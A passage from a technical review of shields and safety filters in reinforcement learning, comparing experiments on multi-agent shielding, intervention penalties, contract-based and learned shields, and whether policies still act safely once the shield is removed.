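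In the real-world tests, a Crazyflie flew a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds with the filter on. Each policy flew five times, and the maximum return was 375. The average return was 263.5 after training with neither filter nor penalty and 316.1 after training with all three changes and α = 1, an improvement of 20 per cent. But a policy trained without the filter and with a penalty of 1 for each step that broke a limit reached 311.7. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without the filter in training, although that policy broke limits in 14.3 per cent of training steps instead of 6.3.

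Larger weights are not reliably better at reducing overrides either. In one task, Markgraf and colleagues trained A2C behind a filter and counted 170 overrides per test episode without a penalty. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 reduced this to about 1, but a weight of 1 reduced it only to 51, with a standard deviation of 80. A few runs that failed to learn probably raised that average.

### Fine-tuning connected cars

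Xu and colleagues also tested an intervention penalty on teams. They started from ten MAPPO policies that drove fast and collided often, because pre-training had stopped early. They fine-tuned each policy on two maps based on real places in Aachen, a roundabout with 16 cars and an intersection with 12. This gave 20 runs per setting.

During fine-tuning, the filter corrected the cars' actions, but MAPPO stored the actions the cars had proposed. Each car received a penalty proportional to how much the filter changed its next speed and steering angle, with a weight of 3. If the filter made a car brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of holding its speed, the penalty was about 0.13. If it changed the car's steering rate by 1 radian per second, the penalty was about 0.49, so steering corrections were penalized relatively heavily.

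The table compares several ways of fine-tuning. In the first two rows, the cars had no filter and received no intervention penalty. The last column shows the results after fine-tuning, with the filter removed.

| Fine-tuning | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, barrier penalty with long prediction | 0.96 | about 0.04 |
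| Filter with long prediction, intervention penalty | 0 | 0.04 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions with braking, intervention penalty | 0 | 0.04 |
| Filter that looks one step ahead, intervention penalty | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Before fine-tuning, the policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometre without a filter. Fine-tuning with the long-prediction filter and the penalty therefore removed about 95 per cent of them. The number of cars reaching their exits rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the cars did not avoid collisions by stopping.

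When the filter was turned back on, it changed 6.1 per cent of the policies' actions, down from 13.7 per cent. This is still far more than one might expect from the collision rate, because the filter intervenes well before a crash and many of the actions it changes would not have caused one.

A comparison with human drivers also suggests that the penalty did not make the cars timid. Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 vehicles recorded on the same roundabout with cars running the fine-tuned policies and their filter. The median travel time was 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 for the human drivers, and there were no collisions. The cars stopped before entering in 2.0 per cent of cases, against 13.8 per cent for the humans. Part of this advantage comes from the broadcasts, which let each car know where the others are going. The ride was much less comfortable, however. Jerk was about four times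 the typical human level, and neither the filter nor the reward discouraged it.

Xu and colleagues credit the penalty with turning the filter's corrections into a learning signal. This is plausible, but they did not fine-tune any policies with the filter alone, so their results cannot separate the penalty's effect from the filter's. The filter could have helped without the penalty, because a car that has to brake after proposing an unsafe action makes less progress, which already lowers its reward. Filtered training also gives the policy more experience of traffic that keeps moving.

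Two other results make the penalty the more likely explanation. Training with the barrier penalty and no filter led to about the same collision rate, so penalizing unsafe proposals can be enough by itself, even if the cars collide while they learn. This does not work for every team, since a barrier-based reward failed with three robots in experiments by Gadipudi and colleagues (described in a later section). The drone policies trained behind a filter with a small penalty did very badly once the filter was removed, so filtered training alone is probably not enough. Fine-tuning the same cars behind the filter with the penalty weight set to zero would test this directly.

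## Experiments with teams whose shields stay on

A team that will always have its shield does not need policies that are safe without it, so shielding does harm only if it reduces reward, slows learning or makes coordination fail. In most experiments with two agents in open space, this harm is small. It grows when the best joint behavior depends on agents making room for each other, because shields that act separately may block that behavior.

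### Two agents on a grid

In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on four small maps where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. An agent earned 100 for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. Most of the agents used CQ-learning, a form of Q-learning in which an agent ignores its teammate until it detects a conflict. The team ran each setting ten times, with 1,000 training episodes per run. The table shows the average reward in the test episodes after training, with the shields still on.

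| Map | Independent Q-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | −10.20 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | −19.17 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 77.33 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | −160.18 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

The shielded agents never collided, while agents using unshielded CQ-learning collided on every map. The central shield also raised CQ-learning's reward on three of the four maps, with by far the largest gain on MIT. Neither kind of shield raised reward on Pentagon, and agents with factored shields also earned slightly less than unshielded agents on SUNY.

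The MIT result is weaker evidence that shields help teams learn than it first appears. The first column shows that independent Q-learners without a shield earned more on that map than any of the CQ-learners, and they also had no collisions in the tests. Avoiding the other agent was therefore not the hard part of the MIT map, and the central shield seems to have made up for a weakness of CQ-learning. The shield may have left the algorithm with fewer conflicts to detect, and so fewer situations where it had to learn about both agents at once.

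Raising the penalty for collisions was a poor substitute for a shield. With higher penalties, independent Q-learners took longer to reach their targets and still collided on some maps. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some stopped pursuing their targets altogether. CQ-learning avoided most collisions with only a modest penalty, but no penalty eliminated them all.

The shielded agents also received a fixed penalty for each override, so these results do not separate the effect of the shield from that of the penalty. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did not test what their agents would do without the shields.

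In 2022, Melcer and colleagues used the same maps with independent Q-learners, slightly different rewards and much longer training, at 2.5 million steps per run. On MIT with fixed starting positions, the average returns were 72.0 with a central shield, 71.6 with per-agent shields they derived from it, and 72.8 with no shield. The large benefit of shielding seen in 2021 had disappeared, which suggests that it came from CQ-learning or from the short training.

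Melcer and colleagues concluded that neither kind of shield was consistently better. This is fair overall, but when the agents started in random positions, the per-agent shields led to lower returns than the central shield on two maps, Pentagon (80.3 against 88.4) and SUNY (73.1 against 78.1). Both gaps are more than twice their standard error. With fixed starts on SUNY, the per-agent shields did better, at 86.6 against 83.3.

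Shields had a clearer advantage in their second task. Two simulated particles with momentum had to pass each other diagonally without colliding or drifting more than 10 units apart in either direction. The agents observed positions and velocities in one version and only positions in the other. Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of values with a neural network.

| What the agents observe | Start | Return, central shield | Return, per-agent shields | Return, no shield | Violations in 100 tests, no shield |
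|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Fixed | 70.9 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 34.3 |
| Positions | Random | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |
| Positions and velocities | Fixed | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 3.0 |
| Positions and velocities | Random | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |

The shield helps most when agents observe only positions, because it adds information that the policy lacks. It can calculate how fast the particles are moving from how their positions change.

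More surprisingly, the stricter per-agent shields beat the central one by about 10 points when the agents observed only positions. With random starts, the difference is more than four times its standard error. A plausible explanation is that the central shield's overrides depend on what the teammate proposes, while a per-agent shield's overrides depend only on its own agent's proposal. An agent with full information can learn to anticipate its teammate, which would explain why the difference vanishes in the last two rows. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, but the results fit the theory that joint overrides make an agent's own actions less predictable.

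### Larger teams

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested four agents, this time with factored shields only. The agents trained with MADDPG for 20,000 episodes to reach targets in an open area. Shielded agents never collided, while unshielded agents collided about 207 times in a task called "cross" and 14,419 times in one called "antipodal".

In the cross task, shielded and unshielded agents earned about the same reward. In the antipodal task, the unshielded agents earned more, despite colliding about 0.7 times per episode. The penalty for a collision was only 1, and agents gained reward by getting closer to their targets, so the unshielded agents could earn more by taking a shorter route even if they collided. Their higher reward therefore does not show that the shield made agents worse at avoiding each other efficiently.

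Agents can get stuck at the borders between factored shields. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* removes these fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it could reach in the next few steps. When agents come close to each other, their shields merge into one that accounts for all their actions, and when the agents separate, the shield splits again. On grid maps with four agents, teams with merging shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets than teams with factored shields.

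The same paper tested teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents that had to spread out over a set of landmarks. It compared merging shields against a filter based on control barrier functions and against a collision penalty, all using MADDPG.

| Agents | Reward, merging shields | Reward, barrier filter | Reward, collision penalty | Collisions, collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 | 1.3 |
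| 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 | 10.0 |
| 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 | 38.2 |

Neither the merging shields nor the barrier filter allowed a collision in the tests. The barrier filter earned slightly more reward with 4 agents and less with 8 and 12, which would make sense if a more cautious method loses more reward as the space gets more crowded. But rewards vary by about 10 between test runs, so the trend is only suggestive. If all the agents gather in one place, the merging shields combine into a single central shield, with all the computation that requires.

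### Good teamwork that separate shields forbid

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses an example with two agents, each choosing 0 or 1, to show the main weakness of per-agent shields. Only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team gets its highest reward from (1, 0). This is the same situation as the doorway example, with 1 for "go" and 0 for "wait".

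Shields that must guarantee safety whatever the teammate does leave only (0, 0), so they remove the best pair even though it is safe.

Melcer and colleagues' 2022 procedure is less strict, but its result depends on the order in which it processes the agents. Starting from (0, 0), it allows the first agent it processes to choose 1 and then has to forbid the other agent from choosing 1.

| Shield | Pairs it permits | Best pair (1, 0) |
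|---|---|---|
| Central | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | Kept |
| Separate, safe against any teammate | (0, 0) | Lost |
| Melcer and colleagues, agent 1 first | (0, 0), (1, 0) | Kept |
| Melcer and colleagues, agent 2 first | (0, 0), (0, 1) | Lost |

The procedure does not use the reward, so it keeps the best pair only by chance. The average number of permitted joint actions does not reveal this problem, because a shield can permit nearly all of them and still forbid the one that the task needs.

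The 2026 paper solves this by giving each agent a promise to keep, which it calls an obligation. A contract is a set of obligations, one per agent, written in temporal logic. In the example, agent 2 could promise always to choose 0. Agent 1's shield can rely on this promise and let agent 1 choose 1.

Before training, a program checks that each candidate contract keeps the team safe if every agent keeps its promise. It then checks that the agents can keep their promises without communicating. To do this, it starts with the set of all states in which no agent has broken a promise. For each state, it looks for a list of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of the listed actions leads to a state in the set. It removes the states for which no such lists exist, and repeats the search until there are none left to remove. The contract passes if the team's starting state is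 still in the set.

The proof works even though agents may rely on each other's promises, which looks circular. The program checks all the promises together, so no agent's safety depends on an assumption the program has left unproven.

Several contracts may pass, and they can lead to very different rewards. The method therefore treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. The team trains under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes and records its average return. After trying every contract, it picks the one with the highest value of

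μ + β √( log(1 + N) / n )

Here μ is the contract's average return, n is the number of blocks it has had, and N is the total number of blocks across all contracts. Older blocks count for less in all three, because the policies keep improving. The second term favors contracts with little recent data, and β sets the strength of this preference. The team switches contracts only between episodes, so it stays safe throughout.

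The paper proves that if some contract in the collection permits the best safe policy, then the best policy available under the contracts is as good as that one. It does not prove that the learners will find such a policy. Each switch also changes the shield, which is one source of non-stationarity in shielded training.

The experiments cover six environments and 15 algorithms, with three runs of a million steps for each combination. The algorithms include independent learners with ordinary shields, with contracts and with no shield. They also include a single shielded learner that controls the whole team, to estimate how much reward is possible with full coordination. All the shields mask unsafe actions before the agents choose, so the results concern the effects of having fewer actions available rather than of having chosen actions overridden.

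Where ordinary per-agent shields could work, contracts increased the reward and brought it close to that of the single learner. The paper shows this in learning curves, without a table of final rewards. In three environments, no ordinary set of per-agent shields could guarantee the safety rule at all:

- In a warehouse, a robot without a load must get out of the way of one that is carrying a requested shelf.
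- In a routing puzzle, an agent must keep off the route reserved for its teammate.
- In a building with two doors, a runner must always have a way back until it reaches its goal, and each door stays open only while another agent stands on a pressure plate.

In the third case, without a contract, the runner's shield has to allow for teammates stepping off their plates at any time. The ordinary shields in the comparison therefore kept the runner out of both doorways, which made the goal unreachable. Under the contract, each teammate promises to stay on its plate until the runner arrives, so the runner can go through.

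The evidence is stronger for contracts than for the method of choosing between them. In the door task, only one contract passed the check, so there was no choice to make. In a foraging task, 390 contracts passed, but many led to low rewards, so the researchers set β to zero to stop the team from repeatedly returning to poor contracts. All the default tasks had only two or three learning agents, and the list of possible contracts grows quickly with team size.

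### Training one agent at a time

Contracts restore safe options, but the agents still learn at the same time and disturb each other's estimates. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) also used shields to avoid this disturbance in tasks where influence between agents can run in only one direction.

In one of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, ten cars drive in a line. The leader speeds up and slows down at random, and nine learning agents control the others. Each agent observes its car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A shield that acts for one car alone cannot guarantee these limits, because the car behind might hit that car and bring it to a halt. Each shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit its car, and the shield of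 the car behind guarantees this.

Once rear-end collisions are impossible, what each car observes depends only on the cars ahead of it, so the cars can learn in order from front to back. The program trains the first follower, fixes its policy, trains the next car behind it, and so on. The cars that have not yet learned act at random, which does no harm because they cannot influence the car that is learning.

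This removes the problem of teammates who change while an agent learns. Brorholt and colleagues prove that each agent's observations during training have the same distribution as in the finished team. They also prove that if each agent finds its best policy and that policy is unique, the final policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can switch to another policy without raising the cost for at least one agent. The team's total cost may still be higher than necessary, because each agent minimizes only its own. For example, a car might follow the one ahead closely by braking hard and often, which would force the cars behind it to keep larger gaps.

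Their second task is a chemical plant with ten production units. Each unit decides which inflows to open and tries to buy as little material as possible without letting its tank overflow or run dry. The table gives the lowest costs that Brorholt and colleagues report for each method. In the car task, the cost is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds.

| Training | Shield | Cost, cars | Cost, chemical plant |
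|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | Yes | 26,435 | 172 |
| One learner for the whole team | Yes | slightly below 71,871 | 292 |
| MAPPO | No | 16,854 | 291 |

The figure of 71,871 is the average cost of shielded cars that act at random, so the single learner had learned almost nothing. It had to choose among 3⁹, or 19,683, joint actions at every step. Training in sequence reduced the average gap from about 80 metres to 29 metres.

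The best MAPPO team kept gaps of about 19 metres, but it risked crashes to do so. Most MAPPO runs did much worse, often with a cost above 100,000, because each step in an unsafe state added 1,600. In the chemical plant, training in sequence was better than both alternatives.

These results do not show how much of the gain comes from the order of training, because the single learner also faced a far larger problem than each separate agent did, and MAPPO had no shield. Brorholt and colleagues did not include the most informative comparison, which would have been nine shielded cars learning separately but at the same time.

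The method also requires that there be no circular dependencies between agents. In the doorway, robots A and B affect each other's results, so neither could learn first without assuming something about the other. Contracts can handle such cases, but the agents still change while they learn.

### Teams in which only some agents have shields

The clearest way to test whether a shield on one agent changes what its teammates learn is to shield only that agent. Chatterji and Acar come closest to doing this, although their shields enforce cooperation rather than prevent accidents.

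Their shields are also probabilistic. Instead of forbidding an action outright, the shield multiplies its probability by an estimate of how safe it is and rescales the results:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

The shield multiplies each action's probability by its safety rating, then divides by the sum of these products over all actions. Suppose an agent keeps its money with probability 0.8 and invests it with probability 0.2. If the safety ratings are 0.1 for keeping and 1 for investing, the products are 0.08 and 0.2, so the shielded agent invests with probability of about 0.71. If the rating for keeping is zero, it always invests.

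Chatterji and Acar used this last kind of shield in a public goods game with five agents. Each agent either keeps a coin or invests it. The game multiplies the invested coins by a random factor f and divides the result equally among all five. They shielded between zero and five of the agents and compared three ways of training with PPO: separate networks, a shared critic, and a shared critic and policy.

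When the average of f was between 1 and 5, cooperation and total reward rose with the number of shielded agents. Part of this rise is automatic because shielded agents always invest, so two shielded agents out of five already account for 40 per cent cooperation. A fairer comparison keeps the number of shielded agents fixed and changes only what the agents share. Teams with a shared policy cooperated as much as the others or more, so at least some of their unshielded agents must have changed their behavior.

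The rules of the game explain why sharing matters. An agent that invests one coin gets back f/5 of it, so investing changes its reward by

f/5 − 1

whatever the others do. A shielded teammate's investment makes an unshielded agent richer, but it adds the same amount whether that agent invests or not. With separate networks, the unshielded agent therefore has no new reason to invest. With a shared policy, the updates from shielded agents push the unshielded ones towards investing too. This happened even when the average of f was 0.5 and each investment lost money for the whole group. The influence came through the shared network and not through the environment.

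In a second game, agents can influence each other. On a grid, they can harvest plants for a small, certain reward or hunt a stag for a large one, but hunting alone brings a penalty. A teammate that reliably hunts makes hunting more worthwhile for an unshielded agent, even if the two share no network.

Chatterji and Acar first shielded both agents in a team of two. A weak shield encouraged hunting only when both agents were near a stag, and a strong one encouraged it everywhere.

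| Shield on both agents | Plants per episode | Stags per episode | Penalties for hunting alone | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Weak | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 80 |
| Strong | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393 |

The unshielded pair learned to avoid the stag, which is a stable outcome because neither agent gains by hunting it alone. The strong shield moved the pair to a better stable outcome. In the doorway, a shield could instead rule out the better of two arrangements. A shield that determines which equilibrium the team reaches can therefore help or harm the team, depending on whether its designer knew which one was better.

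They then put the strong shield on some agents in a team of five. Under all three ways of training, teams with more shielded agents caught more stags. The catch rose fastest with a shared policy, where two shielded agents were enough to put the team well ahead of the others. But the totals include the stags that the shielded agents caught, so those agents could account for some or all of the rise in teams with separate networks.

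The experiments show that shielding some agents can change the unshielded ones through shared parameters. They do not show how strongly a collision shield on one robot affects a teammate that learns with its own network. To measure that effect, researchers would have to report the unshielded agents' behavior separately.

### Shields that change during training

All the shields above rely on a safety rule that someone wrote in advance. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) instead start agents without a model or a safety rule. The agents learn both the shield and the task from experience, and receive a signal whenever a joint action is unsafe.

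For each agent i, a network learns a safety score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1, and the shield permits every action with a score above 0.5. The scores have to work together, so a second formula combines them into a prediction for the joint action:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) )

Training moves F towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0.01 for unsafe ones. F can be low only if at least one agent's score is low, so for every unsafe joint action at least one agent learns to give up its action. The extra function D allows F to be high for a safe joint action even if one of the agents has had to give up its action. The program uses D only in training, and it scales each agent's scores so that the agent always has at least one action with a score of 1.

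In the doorway, "both go" is unsafe, so the score for going must fall for A or B. If it falls for B, B is never allowed to go, even when A waits, although D records "A waits, B goes" as safe. Like the per-agent shields from 2022, a learned shield of this kind therefore gives one robot the right of way and blocks the same safe combination.

The shield changes while the policy learns, which makes the environment non-stationary. MAPPO is especially vulnerable to this because it keeps raising the probability of an action that works well. Melcer and colleagues saw a preferred action become about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next one. If the shield then blocks the preferred action, the agent has to pick one its policy had practically ruled out, and the next update involves enormous gradients or numbers too extreme for the computer to represent.

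A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random. It does not fully solve this problem, because a policy that mostly chooses between two actions already has considerable entropy. If the shield blocks both, the remaining actions may have almost no probability.

Melcer and colleagues instead limit the policy's outputs. The network gives each action a number called a logit, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. A ratio of 10²⁰⁰ corresponds to a difference of about 460. Their training rule stops raising an action's logit once it is 20 above the lowest, and stops lowering it once it is 20 below the highest. This limits the ratio to roughly 485 million, a very strong preference that an update can still reverse. Another term in the training objective pulls each blocked action's logit towards that of the least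 likely permitted action.

They suspect Q-learning would not need such a limit. Its estimates move towards a definite target, while a policy-gradient method can keep pushing a logit in the same direction indefinitely.

The experiments tested the method on the ISR map and on two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents prepare onion soup in a cramped space, with ten runs in each setting. In all three environments, the shielded agents' unsafe actions fell to zero as training went on. These agents had to collide to learn, so the result is weaker than in the earlier experiments, where a shield prevented every collision from the first step.

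On the ISR map, agents without a shield first learned to crash into each other immediately, since a crash ended the episode and spared them the penalties for further moves. The learned shield soon blocked this and pushed the agents towards the real task, so they earned more reward than the unshielded team. In the kitchens, the shielded agents earned almost as much as the unshielded ones, who kept colliding until late in training. A third group had no shield but received a large penalty for collisions, and its agents barely learned to cook. Like the independent Q-learners on the MIT and SUNY maps, they avoided the collision penalty by giving up on the task.

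The published comparison does not include a team trained with a learned shield but no logit limit, so it does not show how much the limit contributes to the final result. The explanation for the unstable updates is still convincing, since it follows from how the policy computes its probabilities. The method also assumes that every state has at least one safe joint action. A drone already flying too fast to stop may have none, so its shield would have to learn to intervene several steps earlier.

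## Experiments that remove the shield from a single agent

Engineers sometimes want to remove a shield after training because it needs more computing power or better sensors than the robot has on board. Whether this is safe depends on which actions the policy chooses without the shield. Researchers test this by training some policies with a shield and some without, then evaluating each policy under both conditions.

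Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, define a policy as dependent on its shield if it does much worse once the shield is off. Comparing a policy trained with a shield to one trained without, both running unshielded, shows whether shielded training turned out better or worse than ordinary training. It does not measure dependence, because a policy can depend heavily on its shield and still do better without it than a policy that never had one. Testing an ordinary policy with a shield shows how much a shield helps a policy that did not train with it.

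### Why policies fail without their shield

Action aliasing is one cause of failure, since the agent receives no penalty for unsafe proposals. In the earlier example, a drone that still proposes to approach the wall at 2 metres per second will hit it once the filter is gone.

The other cause is a lack of experience with danger. The filter never lets the drone get within 20 centimetres of the wall at 1 metre per second. Even a policy that has learned to propose only safe speeds could end up in that state after a gust of wind, and it would not have learned how to recover. A penalty for overrides discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't provide this experience.

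The number of overrides in tests with the shield on helps to show why a policy fails without it. Many overrides mean that the policy still proposes unsafe actions. If there are few, missing experience is the more likely cause. However, even a low override rate can be dangerous. If the shield overrides 1 per cent of steps and each override prevents a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 200 unshielded steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent.

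An early masking experiment isolates the effect of the missing penalty, because the actions it forbids are harmless. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) used PPO to train agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. A mask prevented the agents from selecting units that did not exist or that they could not command.

Masking leaves the policy's score for a forbidden action unchanged. Suppose a policy gives four actions equal scores and the mask forbids one of them. If the agent picks a permitted action and earns a reward of 1, the gradient is 0.67 for the chosen action's score, −0.33 for each of the other two permitted actions, and 0 for the forbidden one. The policy therefore never learns directly that the forbidden action is a bad choice.

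With the mask on, the agents earned 40 on every map. Without it, the same agents earned 33.5 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest, where they selected an invalid unit 150 to 165 times in games of at most 200 steps. They still did far better than agents trained with a penalty instead of a mask, which earned 1 or less on all but the smallest map. An invalid command in this game only wastes time, but an unshielded drone that chose unsafe actions this often would crash almost immediately.

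### Dependence varies between training runs

In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues ran the with-and-without test on a much larger scale, with 880 agents in 88 settings and ten training runs per setting. They tested each final policy 100 times with its shield and 100 times without it.

One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. In the others, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two or three dimensions, starting 100 to 150 metres away. Its speed limit fell as it approached, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. Some shields replaced an unsafe action with that of a backup controller, and others used projection. To detect danger, a shield either used a safe set defined in advance or simulated what would happen if the backup controller took over.

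On the pendulum, PPO agents that recorded their proposed actions did not depend on the shield. Their average return was about 988 out of 1,000 with or without it, even if training had not penalized overrides. PPO agents that recorded the executed actions averaged 851 with the shield and only 307 without it. This fits the theory that on-policy methods need the proposed action. SAC, which is off-policy, did equally well with either record.

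Docking was harder. The table shows the two-dimensional results for PPO agents that recorded their proposed actions. The last column gives the average number of steps per flight on which the agent broke a speed limit.

| Shield in training | Penalty for overrides | Docked with shield | Docked without shield | Speeding steps without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, predefined safe set | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
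| Replacement, predefined safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Replacement, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Replacement, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Projection, predefined safe set | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Projection, predefined safe set | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Projection, simulated backup | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Projection, simulated backup | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

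The agents in the first row docked almost as often without the shield, but they were speeding for most of the flight, so a high docking rate does not mean that a policy is safe. For all four shields, the penalty improved docking once the shield was removed, but it stopped the speeding for only one. The penalty worked better in three dimensions, where it reduced speeding from 133–152 steps to 1–6 for three of the shields. The fourth shield overrode the agents at practically every step, and they almost never docked.

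Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, that chance differences between training runs determine which ones do, and that a penalty makes dependence less likely. As a comparison, they trained agents without a shield and penalized them for speeding. They repeated this for each of the four shields, although the shield played no part in the training. In two dimensions, these four groups docked in 68, 69, 76 and 93 per cent of unshielded tests, so differences of 20 percentage points in the table may be due to chance. Chance does not explain the difference between 1 and 150 speeding steps, since all four groups averaged about 1.

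The penalty for an override was also very small, at 0.001 per step. An agent lost 0.2 for 200 overrides, while it gained 1 for docking. Agents trained without a shield lost at least 0.1 for each speeding step. Hamilton and colleagues rank unshielded training with a penalty as the most effective method overall, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the speeding penalty was at least 100 times the override penalty. They left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

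The larger penalty may also explain why the results for shielded agents vary so much. In all four settings where penalized agents nearly stopped speeding, the unpenalized agents had returns so low that they must have been speeding even with the shield on. Penalized agents in those settings probably received the larger penalty during training too. This cannot be the full explanation, because the same was true of the two projecting shields in the table.

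Hamilton and colleagues also report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. This is weak evidence about the algorithms because the SAC agents rarely docked.

### Two snakes and a penalty of 100

A larger penalty did not solve the problem in another study from the same year. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a two-player version of Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash into it. An already trained agent controlled the opponent, so only one snake was learning.

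At each crossing, the shield estimated the risk of a collision within the next 15 steps for each corridor. It blocked every corridor whose risk exceeded a threshold. If all of them exceeded it, the shield allowed only the safest one. Some agents also received a penalty of 100 for each blocked action, even if they had not tried it. The agents learned with a deep version of Q-learning.

The table shows the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks. It earned 10 for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. Each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

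| Training | Average reward without shield | Wins without shield | Average reward with shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.1 | 870 | 96.0 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold, no penalty | 39.1 | 698 | 93.3 | 906 |
| Shield, 1% threshold, penalty | 60.3 | 776 | 97.5 | 919 |
| Shield, 50% threshold, penalty | 45.1 | 741 | 96.9 | 925 |

All four policies performed about equally well with the shield on, but the policy trained without a shield was clearly the best once it was removed. Training with the penalty closed less than half of the gap in wins between that policy and the one trained with a shield and no penalty.

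Könighofer and colleagues plot the safety violations during training without giving exact counts, but the drop in wins when the shield is removed is a rough guide. No policy lost through a collision while the strict shield was on. With the shield removed, the policy trained without one had 43 fewer wins, the unpenalized shielded policy had 208 fewer, and the two penalized policies had 143 and 184 fewer. The plots show the same order, with the fewest violations after unshielded training.

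They suggest that the penalty fell short because it applied to actions that could lead to a collision several steps later, rather than to the moves that directly caused one. This would make it harder for the agent to identify the danger.

The penalty also did not vary with the size of the risk. With a 1 per cent threshold, entering a corridor with a 2 per cent risk drew the same penalty as entering one with a 90 per cent risk. Losing instead of winning lowers the reward by 200, so a 2 per cent risk of losing warrants a deduction of about 4.

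Lack of experience probably mattered as well. A penalized agent explored each blocked action for only one step, so it learned to avoid dangerous corridors but not how to get out of them. An agent without a shield had to keep playing after a bad turn, so it could learn which situations were still recoverable, which helps whenever a policy makes a mistake.

The study appears to report only one trained policy per setting. With 1,000 games per policy, luck in the games cannot explain the difference between 870 and 776 wins, but luck in training might. The results for a more cautious agent differed in the same direction, which makes luck in training a less likely explanation.

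### Fading out the shield

If a policy has neither experience of danger nor a reason to avoid it, one solution is to let it make some mistakes before the shield is removed completely. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* on six grid-based tasks, such as avoiding patrolling robots or crossing a maze of traps. The agent could not observe the full state, so the shield tracked every state the agent might be in and permitted only actions that were safe in all of them.

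The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In two of the settings, they had a full shield for the first 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability p that gradually fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations per task, with at most one per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
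|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

All 1,867 violations in the third row must have occurred after the shield was removed, almost one for every two of the remaining 4,000 episodes. The policies had clearly relied on the shield. Fading it out nearly eliminated the violations.

If the policy proposes an unsafe action with probability u, the chance that the agent carries it out is

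(1 − p) u

Switching the shield off all at once raises this chance from 0 to u. With u = 0.2, an agent would take an unsafe action about once every five steps. At p = 0.95, the chance is only 1 per cent per step, but the agent already experiences some of the consequences of unsafe actions and can reduce u before p falls further.

Violations were low during the fade partly because the shield was still blocking many unsafe actions. The difference after learning, 5 violations instead of 502, is stronger evidence that the policy itself had improved.

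However, fading a shield gives up its safety guarantee. The agent learns from real violations, and each of the 27 could be a crashed drone. Carr and colleagues recommend the method when a shield is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical for safety. Another option is to fade the shield in a sufficiently accurate simulator.

Even agents whose shield was removed suddenly had fewer violations than those that never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. One likely reason is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was gone, while the snakes were tested without further training. Another is that rewards in these tasks were rare, so an agent without a shield had little chance to learn the task. In the maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the exit after about 47. A temporary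 shield can therefore help an agent find its first rewards, even if the agent must learn to avoid danger later.

### Combining a filter with a graded penalty

The 2022 experiments used the same penalty for every override. *CBF-RL* (2025) instead makes the penalty depend on how unsafe the proposal is. It trains the policy with PPO behind a safety filter based on a control barrier function h, and adds the following term to the reward:

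w [ min(a · v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1 ]

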